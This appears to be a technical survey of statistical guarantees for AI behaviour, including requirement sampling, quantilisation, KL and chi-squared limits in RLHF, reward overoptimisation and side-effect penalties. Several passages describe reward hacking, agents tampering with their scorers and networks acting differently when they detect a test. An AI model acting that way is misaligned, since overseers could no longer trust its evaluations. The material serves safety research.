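A large positive gap means the training results overstated how well the network performs. A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is small too, since a network that fails everywhere also has a small gap.

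The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw $N$ new requirements, test the network on $k$ fresh examples of each, and average the squared violations. Engineers do the same with $N$ random picks from the training requirements, again using fresh examples, and subtract. Theorem 1 says that if all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true gap with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

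$$N = \left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil \quad\text{and}\quad k = \left\lceil\frac1\varepsilon\right\rceil.$$

For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, $\ln(4/0.05) \approx 4.382$, so

$$N = \lceil 8 \times 4.382 / 0.01\rceil = 3{,}506, \qquad k = 10.$$

The test therefore needs 10 examples for each of 3,506 fresh requirements, plus the same number of examples for the training side, for a total of $2 \times 3{,}506 \times 10 = 70{,}120$.

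The error has two sources. The first is chance in which requirements are sampled, which adds at most 0.025 to each of the two averages by Hoeffding's inequality, as in the test-set calculation. The second is a bias from testing each requirement on only a few examples. Suppose a network has a loss of 1 on half the examples and 0 on the rest, and the threshold is ½. The true violation is zero, but some samples of $k = 10$ examples will average above ½, and those that average below ½ count as zero, so the expected measured violation is $1/(8k) = 0.0125$. For any requirement, the bias is at most $1/(4k) = 0.025$, so each average is within 0.05 of its true value and their difference is within 0.1.

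As in the test-set calculation, the number of parameters does not matter, as long as engineers stop changing the network before anyone draws the test requirements. Each requirement then contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the average of these numbers converges at the same rate whether the network has ten parameters or a trillion. How training found the network does not matter either, nor does the number of other solutions that fit the training data equally well.

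The network's size matters if the same requirements are used both to choose the network and to judge it, because the guarantee then has to cover every network that training might have chosen. For a model the size of openpilot's, with 382 million parameters stored in 16 bits each, testers would need about 210 billion requirements by a standard calculation, even if they knew the exact loss on each one. Comparing 1,000 finished networks on the same fresh draws takes far fewer, raising $N$ only from 3,506 to 9,032.

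An error of 0.1 is quite coarse because the risk uses the squared excess. A network that exceeds every threshold by 0.3 has a risk of 0.09, which cannot reliably be distinguished from zero with this test. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

### A better estimator and a simpler certificate

The number of examples in Theorem 1 grows like $1/\varepsilon^3$, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a second estimator for which it grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. It tests most requirements on a single example, which is cheap but gives a biased answer. It then estimates corrections by testing progressively fewer requirements on 2, 4, 8 and more examples. Each correction compares the score from a full sample with the average score from its two halves:

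$$\Delta = L\left(\frac{A+B}{2}\right) - \frac{L(A)+L(B)}{2},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the average losses in the two halves and $L$ is the squared violation. Most of the random error cancels in the subtraction. The corrections vary less and less as the samples grow, so a few of the expensive ones are enough.

The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no method can improve on $1/\varepsilon^2$ by more than a constant factor, for either the number of requirements or the number of examples. Even someone told the exact score on each sampled requirement would still have to estimate an average over the population, which is no easier than estimating how often a biased coin lands heads.

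With the sample sizes used in the proof, the second estimator needs fewer examples than the simple method only for errors below about 0.0015. For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, it needs about 4 million examples and over a million fresh requirements, far more than the simple method. A version tuned for practice would probably need much less data, but the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate alone does not make the test feasible.

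The paper's certificate looks more useful. It accepts a network only if the network passes every sampled requirement, and it does not estimate the gap. If a network passes 600 requirements, each tested on 35 examples (21,000 in total), we can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of requirements by more than 0.1. A test with 35 examples has at least an even chance of detecting a miss that large. If more than 1% of requirements had such misses, each test would have at least a 0.5% chance of detecting one, so the network would pass all 600 with probability at most about $e^{-3} \approx 5\%$.

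This certificate can reject a good network because of a single unlucky sample. Suppose every requirement allows failure on 10% of examples and the network fails on 5%. It has about a 10% chance of failing any one test, so it will almost certainly fail at least one of the 600. A margin of 0.1 is also far too large for collisions, because it would let through a network that hits 11% of obstacles when the threshold is 1%. Reducing the margin to 0.001 would require about 350,000 examples per requirement.

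### Training on all the requirements at once

Minimising the average loss over requirements would repeat the original mistake, because better imitation could again make up for hitting obstacles. The paper's training method, proxy-boosting, changes the weights of the requirements as it goes:

1. Give all $n$ training requirements equal weight.
2. Train a network to minimise the weighted average of their losses.
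3. Test it on fresh examples of each requirement, and multiply that requirement's weight by $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is the measured loss minus the threshold and $\eta$ is a small step size. Then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Repeat for $B$ rounds, and use the networks as an ensemble that picks one of them at random for each drive.

A requirement that the networks keep violating gains weight until training has to deal with it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the ensemble meets every training requirement with high probability, on two assumptions. Some single network must satisfy all the requirements with room to spare, and each round of training must come close to the best possible result for its weights. Let $\rho$ be the room to spare minus the training error. Then it is enough to test one example per requirement in each round and to run

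$$B \ge \frac{32\ln\big((n+1)/\delta\big)}{\rho^2}$$

rounds. With 1,000 requirements, $\rho = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, that comes to about 31,700 rounds, each of which produces a network. Even with unlimited examples in each round, the paper's more general bound needs about 1,400. Nobody would train that many large networks from scratch, so a practical version would have to update one network in small steps, and the proof does not show that this works.

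The second assumption is also strong. No theorem shows that gradient descent gets close to the best possible average loss for every set of weights, and the assumption covers new examples as well as the training data. The guarantee applies to the ensemble's average loss, so some networks in the ensemble may violate a requirement badly. It also doesn't cover requirements outside the training list. The main question the paper leaves open is how many training requirements a large network needs before success carries over to new ones, so the test on fresh requirements is still necessary.

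### What the test on fresh requirements leaves out

The guarantee in Theorem 1 covers only the population of requirements that people can sample. If nobody has thought to include pedestrians in fog, the test will never draw them, and neither a bigger sample nor thousands of near-copies of the same requirement will help. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that it may share blind spots with the network it is testing. This risk is serious because capable models tend to make the same mistakes.

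The list also has the problem of unknown preferences. "Stop fully at stop signs" expresses a judgement that drivers who roll through are wrong, which no recording of their driving could have supplied. Writing requirements by hand has the advantage of stating normative assumptions openly instead of hiding them in an imitation loss. But neither this theorem nor any other in the paper limits how far the population of requirements can be from what people want, so the theorem gives a statistical guarantee about only part of the specification problem. For a few tasks, such as proving a stated theorem, a sound checker can solve the rest of the problem.

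The risk is still an average, so a fatal error on one requirement in 1,000 adds at most 0.001 to it. People can offset this by giving a danger more weight, but only if they have thought of it.

The draws must also be independent. Suppose engineers write 100 basic scenarios and make 35 variations of each, for a total of 3,500 requirements. If the network does equally well on all variations of a scenario, these requirements give no more information than 100 independent ones, and the allowance for luck in the population average rises from 0.025 to about 0.15. A program that generates requirements at random by a fixed method can provide independent draws. But once engineers have changed the network in response to the failures, they need new draws for the next test.

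Finally, each test must measure what it is supposed to. An agent that tampers with a scorer gets a low loss on that requirement without meeting it, and if all the requirements use the same flawed simulator, passing many of them doesn't protect against the flaw. If a network behaves differently when it detects a test, its results on the examples are not a reliable guide to its behavior in real use. Side effects need their own requirements, or a separate limit on how far a network may depart from a trusted one.

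### Whether a loss can be aligned with a goal at all

Alex Turner, who questioned Hubinger's counts of parameter settings, objects to the aim of finding a loss that is "aligned with" human goals. He argues that a loss is a calculation that changes a network during training, not a goal that the network then adopts.

Turner asks what we should expect if someone announces a loss perfectly aligned with writing good novels. The claim might mean that a network can get a low loss only by writing a good novel, that this is true in an idealised mathematical version of the problem, or that training a particular network on a particular dataset with this loss produces a model that people can easily prompt to write good novels. Only the last interpretation is about the network that training produces. Turner would rather developers describe the thinking and behaviour they want in the network, and then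 explain why this loss, in this training setup, should produce them.

The CoinRun agents support the objection, because they learned to run to the right even though their reward was correct on every training level. "The agent wants to minimise its loss" is just as ambiguous. It could describe a network that tries to make accurate predictions, or one that tries to keep a low number in the memory where its loss is stored. The first would be useful, but the second might tamper with its own scoring.

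According to the best reply to Turner, it is still useful to ask whether bad behaviour would get a high loss. If it would, gradient descent should correct it given enough time, and developers can concentrate on failures of optimisation and on mistakes that do serious damage before training corrects them. If bad behaviour gets a low loss, training creates no pressure to remove it and may reinforce it. According to the same reply, selecting a network for low loss across a wide range of situations also gives us some reason to expect low loss in others. Another reply was that when a reward already favours exactly the behaviour people want, replacing it with one that sometimes favours something else would seem only to make matters worse, even if the agent still learns the wrong goal.

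This answer supports a weaker sense of "aligned", in which the loss gives worse scores to worse behaviour in the situations where someone computes it. That is enough for Theorem 1, which uses the losses only to measure a finished network and so holds whatever the network's goal is, if it has one. Turner's objection is stronger against the training method, whose proof assumes that each round produces a network with a low loss on new examples. It is also stronger against any hope that such a network will behave well in situations that no requirement covers.

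## Limiting departures from a trusted baseline

No list of requirements covers every situation, but when people find some existing behaviour acceptable, such as ordinary human driving or a language model's responses before its final training, they can use it as a baseline and limit how far optimisation moves the network away from it. The limit applies to the network's behaviour rather than its parameters, so it can hold for a network of any size, whichever solution training finds. Its value depends on how much harm the baseline already does and how people measure distance from it.

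### Drawing from the top one per cent

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2015 for agents whose score leaves out something people care about. The agent starts from a trusted distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as how often a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by score and draws at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to $\gamma$. When $q = 1$, it imitates the baseline, and as $q$ approaches 0, it chooses the highest-scoring action that the baseline takes.

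Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be a cost of action $a$ that the score misses. The agent's probability $Q(a)$ of taking an action is never more than $\gamma(a)/q$, so

$$\mathbb E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac1q\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac1q\,\mathbb E_\gamma[c].$$

The proof works for every such cost, so nobody has to know what the cost is.

Suppose a driving planner draws 10,000 manoeuvres from a model of human drivers and scores them by travel time. One human manoeuvre in a million forces a cyclist off the road, and the score does not penalise this. With $q = 0.01$, the planner picks at random from the 100 fastest manoeuvres, so it forces a cyclist off the road at most 100 times as often as the human model, or once in 10,000 manoeuvres. It reaches this rate only if nearly all the dangerous manoeuvres are among the fastest 1%, which is plausible because cutting off a cyclist saves time. A planner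 that always took the fastest possible manoeuvre might force a cyclist off the road every time.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where Taylor worked, explains that no other strategy with the same guarantee can get a higher average score. If a strategy gave some action $a$ a probability above $\gamma(a)/q$, the guarantee would fail, because the whole hidden cost might lie on that action. Under this cap, a strategy gets the highest average score by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

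The guarantee limits harm to a multiple of the baseline's, so it is vacuous when the baseline is harmful enough. If people caused serious harm in 2% of cases, the bound for $q = 0.01$ would be 200%. The guarantee also does not cover hidden benefits. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, considers actions with large unforeseen effects, both good and bad. These effects may cancel out when a human acts, but a quantiliser can keep the bad ones and lose the good ones, so only exact imitation is safe in that case.

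Repeated decisions can also weaken the guarantee. When an agent quantilises each decision separately, the factor stays at 100 if hidden harms simply add up across decisions, but a harm that needs a particular combination of ten actions can become $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ times as likely. Quantilising whole plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans, which is harder to obtain than one over single actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of this approach for policies that act over many steps.

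### How far a language model moves

Developers of language models use best-of-$n$ sampling, which is closely related to quantilisation. The model writes $n$ responses, a reward model (a network trained to predict which responses people prefer) scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Because that response is one of $n$ draws from the baseline, its expected hidden harm is at most $n$ times that of a single draw.

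The more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, changes the model itself. It rewards high scores and penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, computed here over whole responses instead of single tokens. For a prompt with possible responses $y$, a reward $r$ and an original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

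$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. If two responses were equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$.

Best-of-$n$ sampling has a KL divergence too, and one can calculate it when every response is rare and no two have the same score. Let $u$ be the share of the original model's responses that score lower than a given response. For an ordinary response, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, which gives

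$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 64$ this is $4.16 - 0.98 \approx 3.2$ nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has just two possible responses, each with probability ½, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however large $n$ is. When no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n = 64$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this bound is about 0.008 nats, so the formula is accurate for most long responses.

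### True reward rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of what happens as a model moves away from its baseline. In place of people, the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, treating its scores as the true reward and using them to label pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on these labels. Their scores were the measured reward, which the language model was optimized to raise.

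At first both rewards went up. Then the true reward peaked and fell while the measured reward kept rising, which the paper calls overoptimisation. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty's. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at 6.25 nats with a gain of 1.25, and the whole gain is gone by 25 nats. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

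Two of the 2022 findings are evidence against using KL as a general measure of safety. First, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same point, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other. Second, adding a KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this may depend on the training settings.

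How large a KL budget is worth using depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling for a simplified model in which true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once the KL budget $K$ exceeds about $\log(pM)$, further optimisation mostly exploits errors in the reward model. Here $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average.

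With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the data term is 13.3 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to 15.6 nats, and the ceiling on the gain by only 8%. Growth was similarly slow in experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward. As the number of comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

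Reversing the sign of the reward in the first half of the proof turns this ceiling on improvement into a limit on harm. If true reward follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ under the original model, a KL budget of $K$ can lower its average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-64 uses 3.2 nats, so the limit is 2.5 standard deviations. This limit depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare, so it gives no protection when the baseline has a small risk of catastrophe.

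### When small divergences allow huge scores

The shape of the reward model's errors matters as much as their size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. They prove that when the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average measured reward while its KL divergence from that model is arbitrarily small.

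The proof takes responses that score above some threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score. The cost in KL is roughly

$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

The table shows this for $c = 10$. In the heavy-tailed case $\Pr(U>t) = t^{-3}$, and in the light-tailed case it is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of a score above $t$ | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
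|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, a model can achieve the same gain in score with almost no KL divergence from the baseline by relying on rarer, more extreme responses. If the true value $V$ is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero also means almost no change in average $V$, so the model's measured reward can be very large while its responses are on average no better than before.

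The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely produce a different kind of policy. They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly bell-shaped on the most realistic test, which used 16,000 responses from a chatbot. They then searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have moved the policy 13 nats from the baseline and raised the average score by less than 0.03, which makes it a very poor exploit. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it cannot rule out better exploits.

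Light-tailed error does not by itself guarantee that weakening the penalty raises the true value. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. But suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly and makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling responses with lucky errors, and selecting ever higher scores brings the average true value back to where it started. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence between error and true value explains the fall in true reward that researchers saw in 2022.

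One remedy is to keep the reward between fixed lower and upper limits. That can introduce a new specification error, since a trading agent would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both reach the lower limit.

### A stricter measure of distance

KL divergence allows extreme responses because it depends only on the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

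$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right].$$

In the second row of the table above, where the KL is 0.02, the chi-squared divergence is about a million.

The difference is large for rare harms. Suppose the original model gives one harmful response in a million, and engineers set each kind of limit just loose enough to permit best-of-64 sampling.

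| What the engineers limit | Limit | Highest possible rate of the harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Each response's probability, relative to the original | 64 times | 0.0064% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 31 | 0.56% |
| KL divergence | 3.2 nats | 27% |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence to prove a lower bound on true reward. They call a measured reward $\tilde R$ a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a correlation $r > 0$ in the situations the baseline policy meets. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Let $x$ be the policy's gain in measured reward over the baseline, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

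$$\frac1r\left(x - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}\right).$$

For a policy that acts over many steps, $\mu$ is the occupancy measure, which records how often the policy is in each situation and what it does there. The usual KL penalty compares only the choices made in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy chose almost the same actions as the baseline, giving slightly less insulin at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost all penalties based only on actions fail to guarantee a lower bound on true reward.

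The experiments covered five tasks. In the traffic task the proxy was average speed, and without a limit the self-driving cars blocked motorway entrances so that traffic already on the road could move freely. The table gives the true reward, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Task | Baseline | No limit | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
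| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes (gridworld) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Even the weaker penalty prevented the worst outcomes. The advantage of chi-squared was large for glucose control and small for the chatbot, where a single response counts as one action and the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent. These figures make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because they show results at the penalty strength that worked best under the true reward, which an engineer would not normally know.

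In 2026 a sharper bound followed. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation, which gives a gain of at least

$$r\,x - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - x^2}.$$

For $r = 0.8$, $x = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, this bound guarantees a gain of 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 from the earlier formula. If $r$ is 0.5 instead, neither formula guarantees any gain. For $x > 0$, both are positive exactly when $x^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$, so the sharper bound doesn't guarantee improvement for any policy that the earlier one doesn't. But it is a better training objective, since policies trained on it had higher worst-case rewards than those from the earlier method.

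Both bounds fail if the policy enters situations that the baseline never visits, because the correlation there is unconstrained. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method sometimes entered such situations, partly because the network that estimates the divergence had too little training. Their worst-case scores leave out those runs. The correlation is also unknown when the true reward is hidden, and they chose $r$ by trying several values. Where people can judge behaviour, they could estimate the correlation by rating a sample of the baseline's behaviour.

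### Penalising changes to the world

The steering controller that spun a car had no penalty on steering. Limiting the controller's behaviour would have helped only if engineers had a trusted controller to compare it with. Side-effect penalties instead compare the state of the world with what it would have been if the agent had taken a harmless action, usually doing nothing.

Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines the reachability of state $s$ from state $s'$ as

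$$\mathcal R(s'; s) = \max_\pi \mathbb E\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(s';\,s)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get there and $\gamma_r$, at most 1, discounts long journeys. If $s_t$ is the current state, $b_t$ the baseline state and $\mathcal S$ the set of all states, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(\mathcal R(b_t; s) - \mathcal R(s_t; s),\ 0\big).$$

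In a typical gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, a box is in the agent's way. Suppose the box can stand on six squares, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner where the agent can never get it out. About five-sixths of the states then become unreachable, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the penalty is about 0.83. A detour that leaves the box movable has no penalty but takes two more steps. If the agent loses one point per step, it prefers the detour once the penalty's weight exceeds 2.4.

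Attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner and colleagues proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Designers supply auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With $a_0$ for doing nothing, the agent's modified reward, as Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set it out, is

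$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}.$$

Suppose doing nothing leaves three auxiliary values at 10, 6 and 4. An action that changes them to 9, 6 and 4 has a penalty of $1/20 = 0.05$, and one that changes them to 4, 0 and 12 has a penalty of $20/20 = 1$. The increase from 4 to 12 counts as well as the decreases, so the agent is also penalised for gaining power it does not need, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses.

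The auxiliary rewards need not resemble what people want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated rewards led to cautious but effective behaviour, and that variants of the method compared favourably with a reachability penalty across several gridworlds. A plausible reason is that an action with large effects on many goals probably also affects the goal that people have but did not specify. This is not a proof, and the method would not penalise a harm that barely changes any of the auxiliary values.

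Both penalties need a baseline, and every obvious choice has a flaw. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make, so it has a reason to prevent them. If the baseline is the world as it would be now had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, a robot that delivers medicine has an incentive to make the patient ill again, because without the robot the patient would not have recovered. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment removes both incentives, but it can miss delayed effects unless the calculation extends far enough into the future. For a car at motorway speed, doing nothing is dangerous, so someone has to design a safe default, such as slowing down and pulling over.

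The original form of attainable utility preservation also requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary reward, which nobody can compute for a large language model acting in the real world. Overman and Bayati replaced these values with scores from weaker overseers. The resulting penalty reduced harmful actions by language-model agents in code editing and text-based games.

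## Bounds on average loss for networks with billions of parameters

A generalisation bound is a statistical guarantee against one form of deviation, in which a network does well on its training data and badly on other data like it. The bound relates the network's average loss on the training examples, which engineers can compute, to its average loss on new examples of the same kind, which they cannot. A limit on distance from a baseline instead compares the network with some other behaviour that people trust.

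Classical bounds on average loss grow with the number of parameters. For a large network they are vacuous, meaning too loose to rule anything out (for instance, an error rate of at most 100%). A bound can instead depend on the number of bits needed to describe the trained network, which may be far fewer than the bits its parameters occupy.

### A bound from the length of a description

Suppose someone chose a network before seeing $n$ independent examples. If its true error rate is $R$ and its error rate on the examples is $\hat R$, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

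$$\Pr\big(R \ge \hat R + \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To cover the training examples as well, the margin must hold simultaneously for every network that training might have returned.

Before looking at the data, engineers agree on a code that writes each network $h$ as a string of $K(h)$ bits, with no string forming the start of another. For any such code, the numbers $2^{-K(h)}$ add up to at most 1. The engineers can therefore allow each network a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-K(h)}$, and the chance that the margin fails for any network at all is still at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to this allowance and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

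$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The table shows the margin for a network with a billion parameters and 100 million independent examples, at 95% confidence.

| Description of the network | Length in bits | Margin added to the training error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 16 billion | 7.4 |
| 4 bits per parameter | 4 billion | 3.7 |
| 1 bit per parameter | 1 billion | 1.9 |
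| A much shorter code | 1 million | 0.06 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bounds in the first three rows are vacuous. A margin below 10 percentage points requires fewer than about 0.03 bits of description per training example. The same calculation gave the figure of 210 billion requirements that testers would need to judge an openpilot-sized network on the requirements used to train it.

Most parameter settings have no short description. Strings of up to a million bits can describe at most about $2^{1{,}000{,}001}$ networks, out of $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible ones. The margin is therefore unknown until someone trains the network, compresses it and measures the result. Training tends to find simple functions, which is a reason to expect some success in compressing them. If the compression changes the network, the guarantee applies to the compressed version and is calculated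 from that version's training error.

### Priors and posteriors

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this argument from single networks to probability distributions over parameter settings. The prior $P$ is a distribution that people fix before seeing the training data, such as the distribution of random starting weights. The posterior $Q$ is any distribution they choose afterwards, for example one centred on the trained weights. Despite its name, $Q$ need not come from Bayes' rule. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, give the classic version, due to David McAllester. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

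$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

where $R(Q)$ is the average error of networks drawn at random from $Q$. If $Q$ always returns the same network and $P$ gives that network a probability of $2^{-K}$, the divergence is $K\ln 2$, and the result is the earlier bound with a slightly larger constant.

If $Q$ is instead the prior restricted to a region of parameter space, the divergence is $\ln(1/v)$, where $v$ is the region's share of the prior. A larger solution volume therefore gives a better guarantee. With 1,000 examples and a region that holds one millionth of the prior, the margin is about 10 percentage points. If the networks in the region make no training errors, a sharper form of the theorem limits the true error to 2.0%, close to the 1.7% from the guess-and-check calculation with the same numbers.

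Current volume estimates are too small to give useful bounds for real language models. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M, one in $10^{3.6\times10^8}$, gives a divergence of about 830 million nats, while writing down the parameters at 16 bits each takes about 340 million. The true volume may be much larger than their estimate, but for now the useful bounds for large networks come from compression.

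In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy computed non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Lotfi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2024. Because the words in a document depend on each other, they had to treat whole documents as the independent examples, and modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), Lotfi and colleagues' method required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance.

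### Counting tokens instead of documents

Lotfi and colleagues then found a way to count single tokens, and Finzi and colleagues sharpened it. At each position in the training text, keep the preceding text as it is and imagine drawing the next token afresh from the true distribution. The bound covers the model's expected loss on this fresh token, averaged over all positions. For a model with $N$ parameters stored at $b$ bits each, trained on $D$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, it is

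$$R \le \hat R + C\ln V + \sqrt{2C} + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + g, \qquad C \approx \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2.$$

The term $\sqrt{2C}$ accounts for mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess. Without this mixing, a model could assign zero probability to the actual next token, making its loss infinite. $\Sigma$ measures how much the losses vary around the values expected under the model's own probabilities. The last term, $g$, is the loss added by quantisation (storing parameters at lower precision), which is unrelated to quantilisation.

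Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 50,000 possible tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio of tokens to parameters is roughly compute-optimal, meaning it gives the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. In this case, $C$ is about 1/9.

| Term | Size in nats per token |
|---|---|
| $C\ln V$ | 1.2 |
| Mixing with a uniform guess, $\sqrt{2C}$ | 0.5 |
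| Quantisation, $g$ | 0.1 |
| Scatter of the losses, $\Sigma\sqrt C$ | 0.03 |

The total is about 1.8 nats. Adding it to the training loss of about 2 nats gives a bound of about 3.8. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is far from vacuous, but it is loose. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45.

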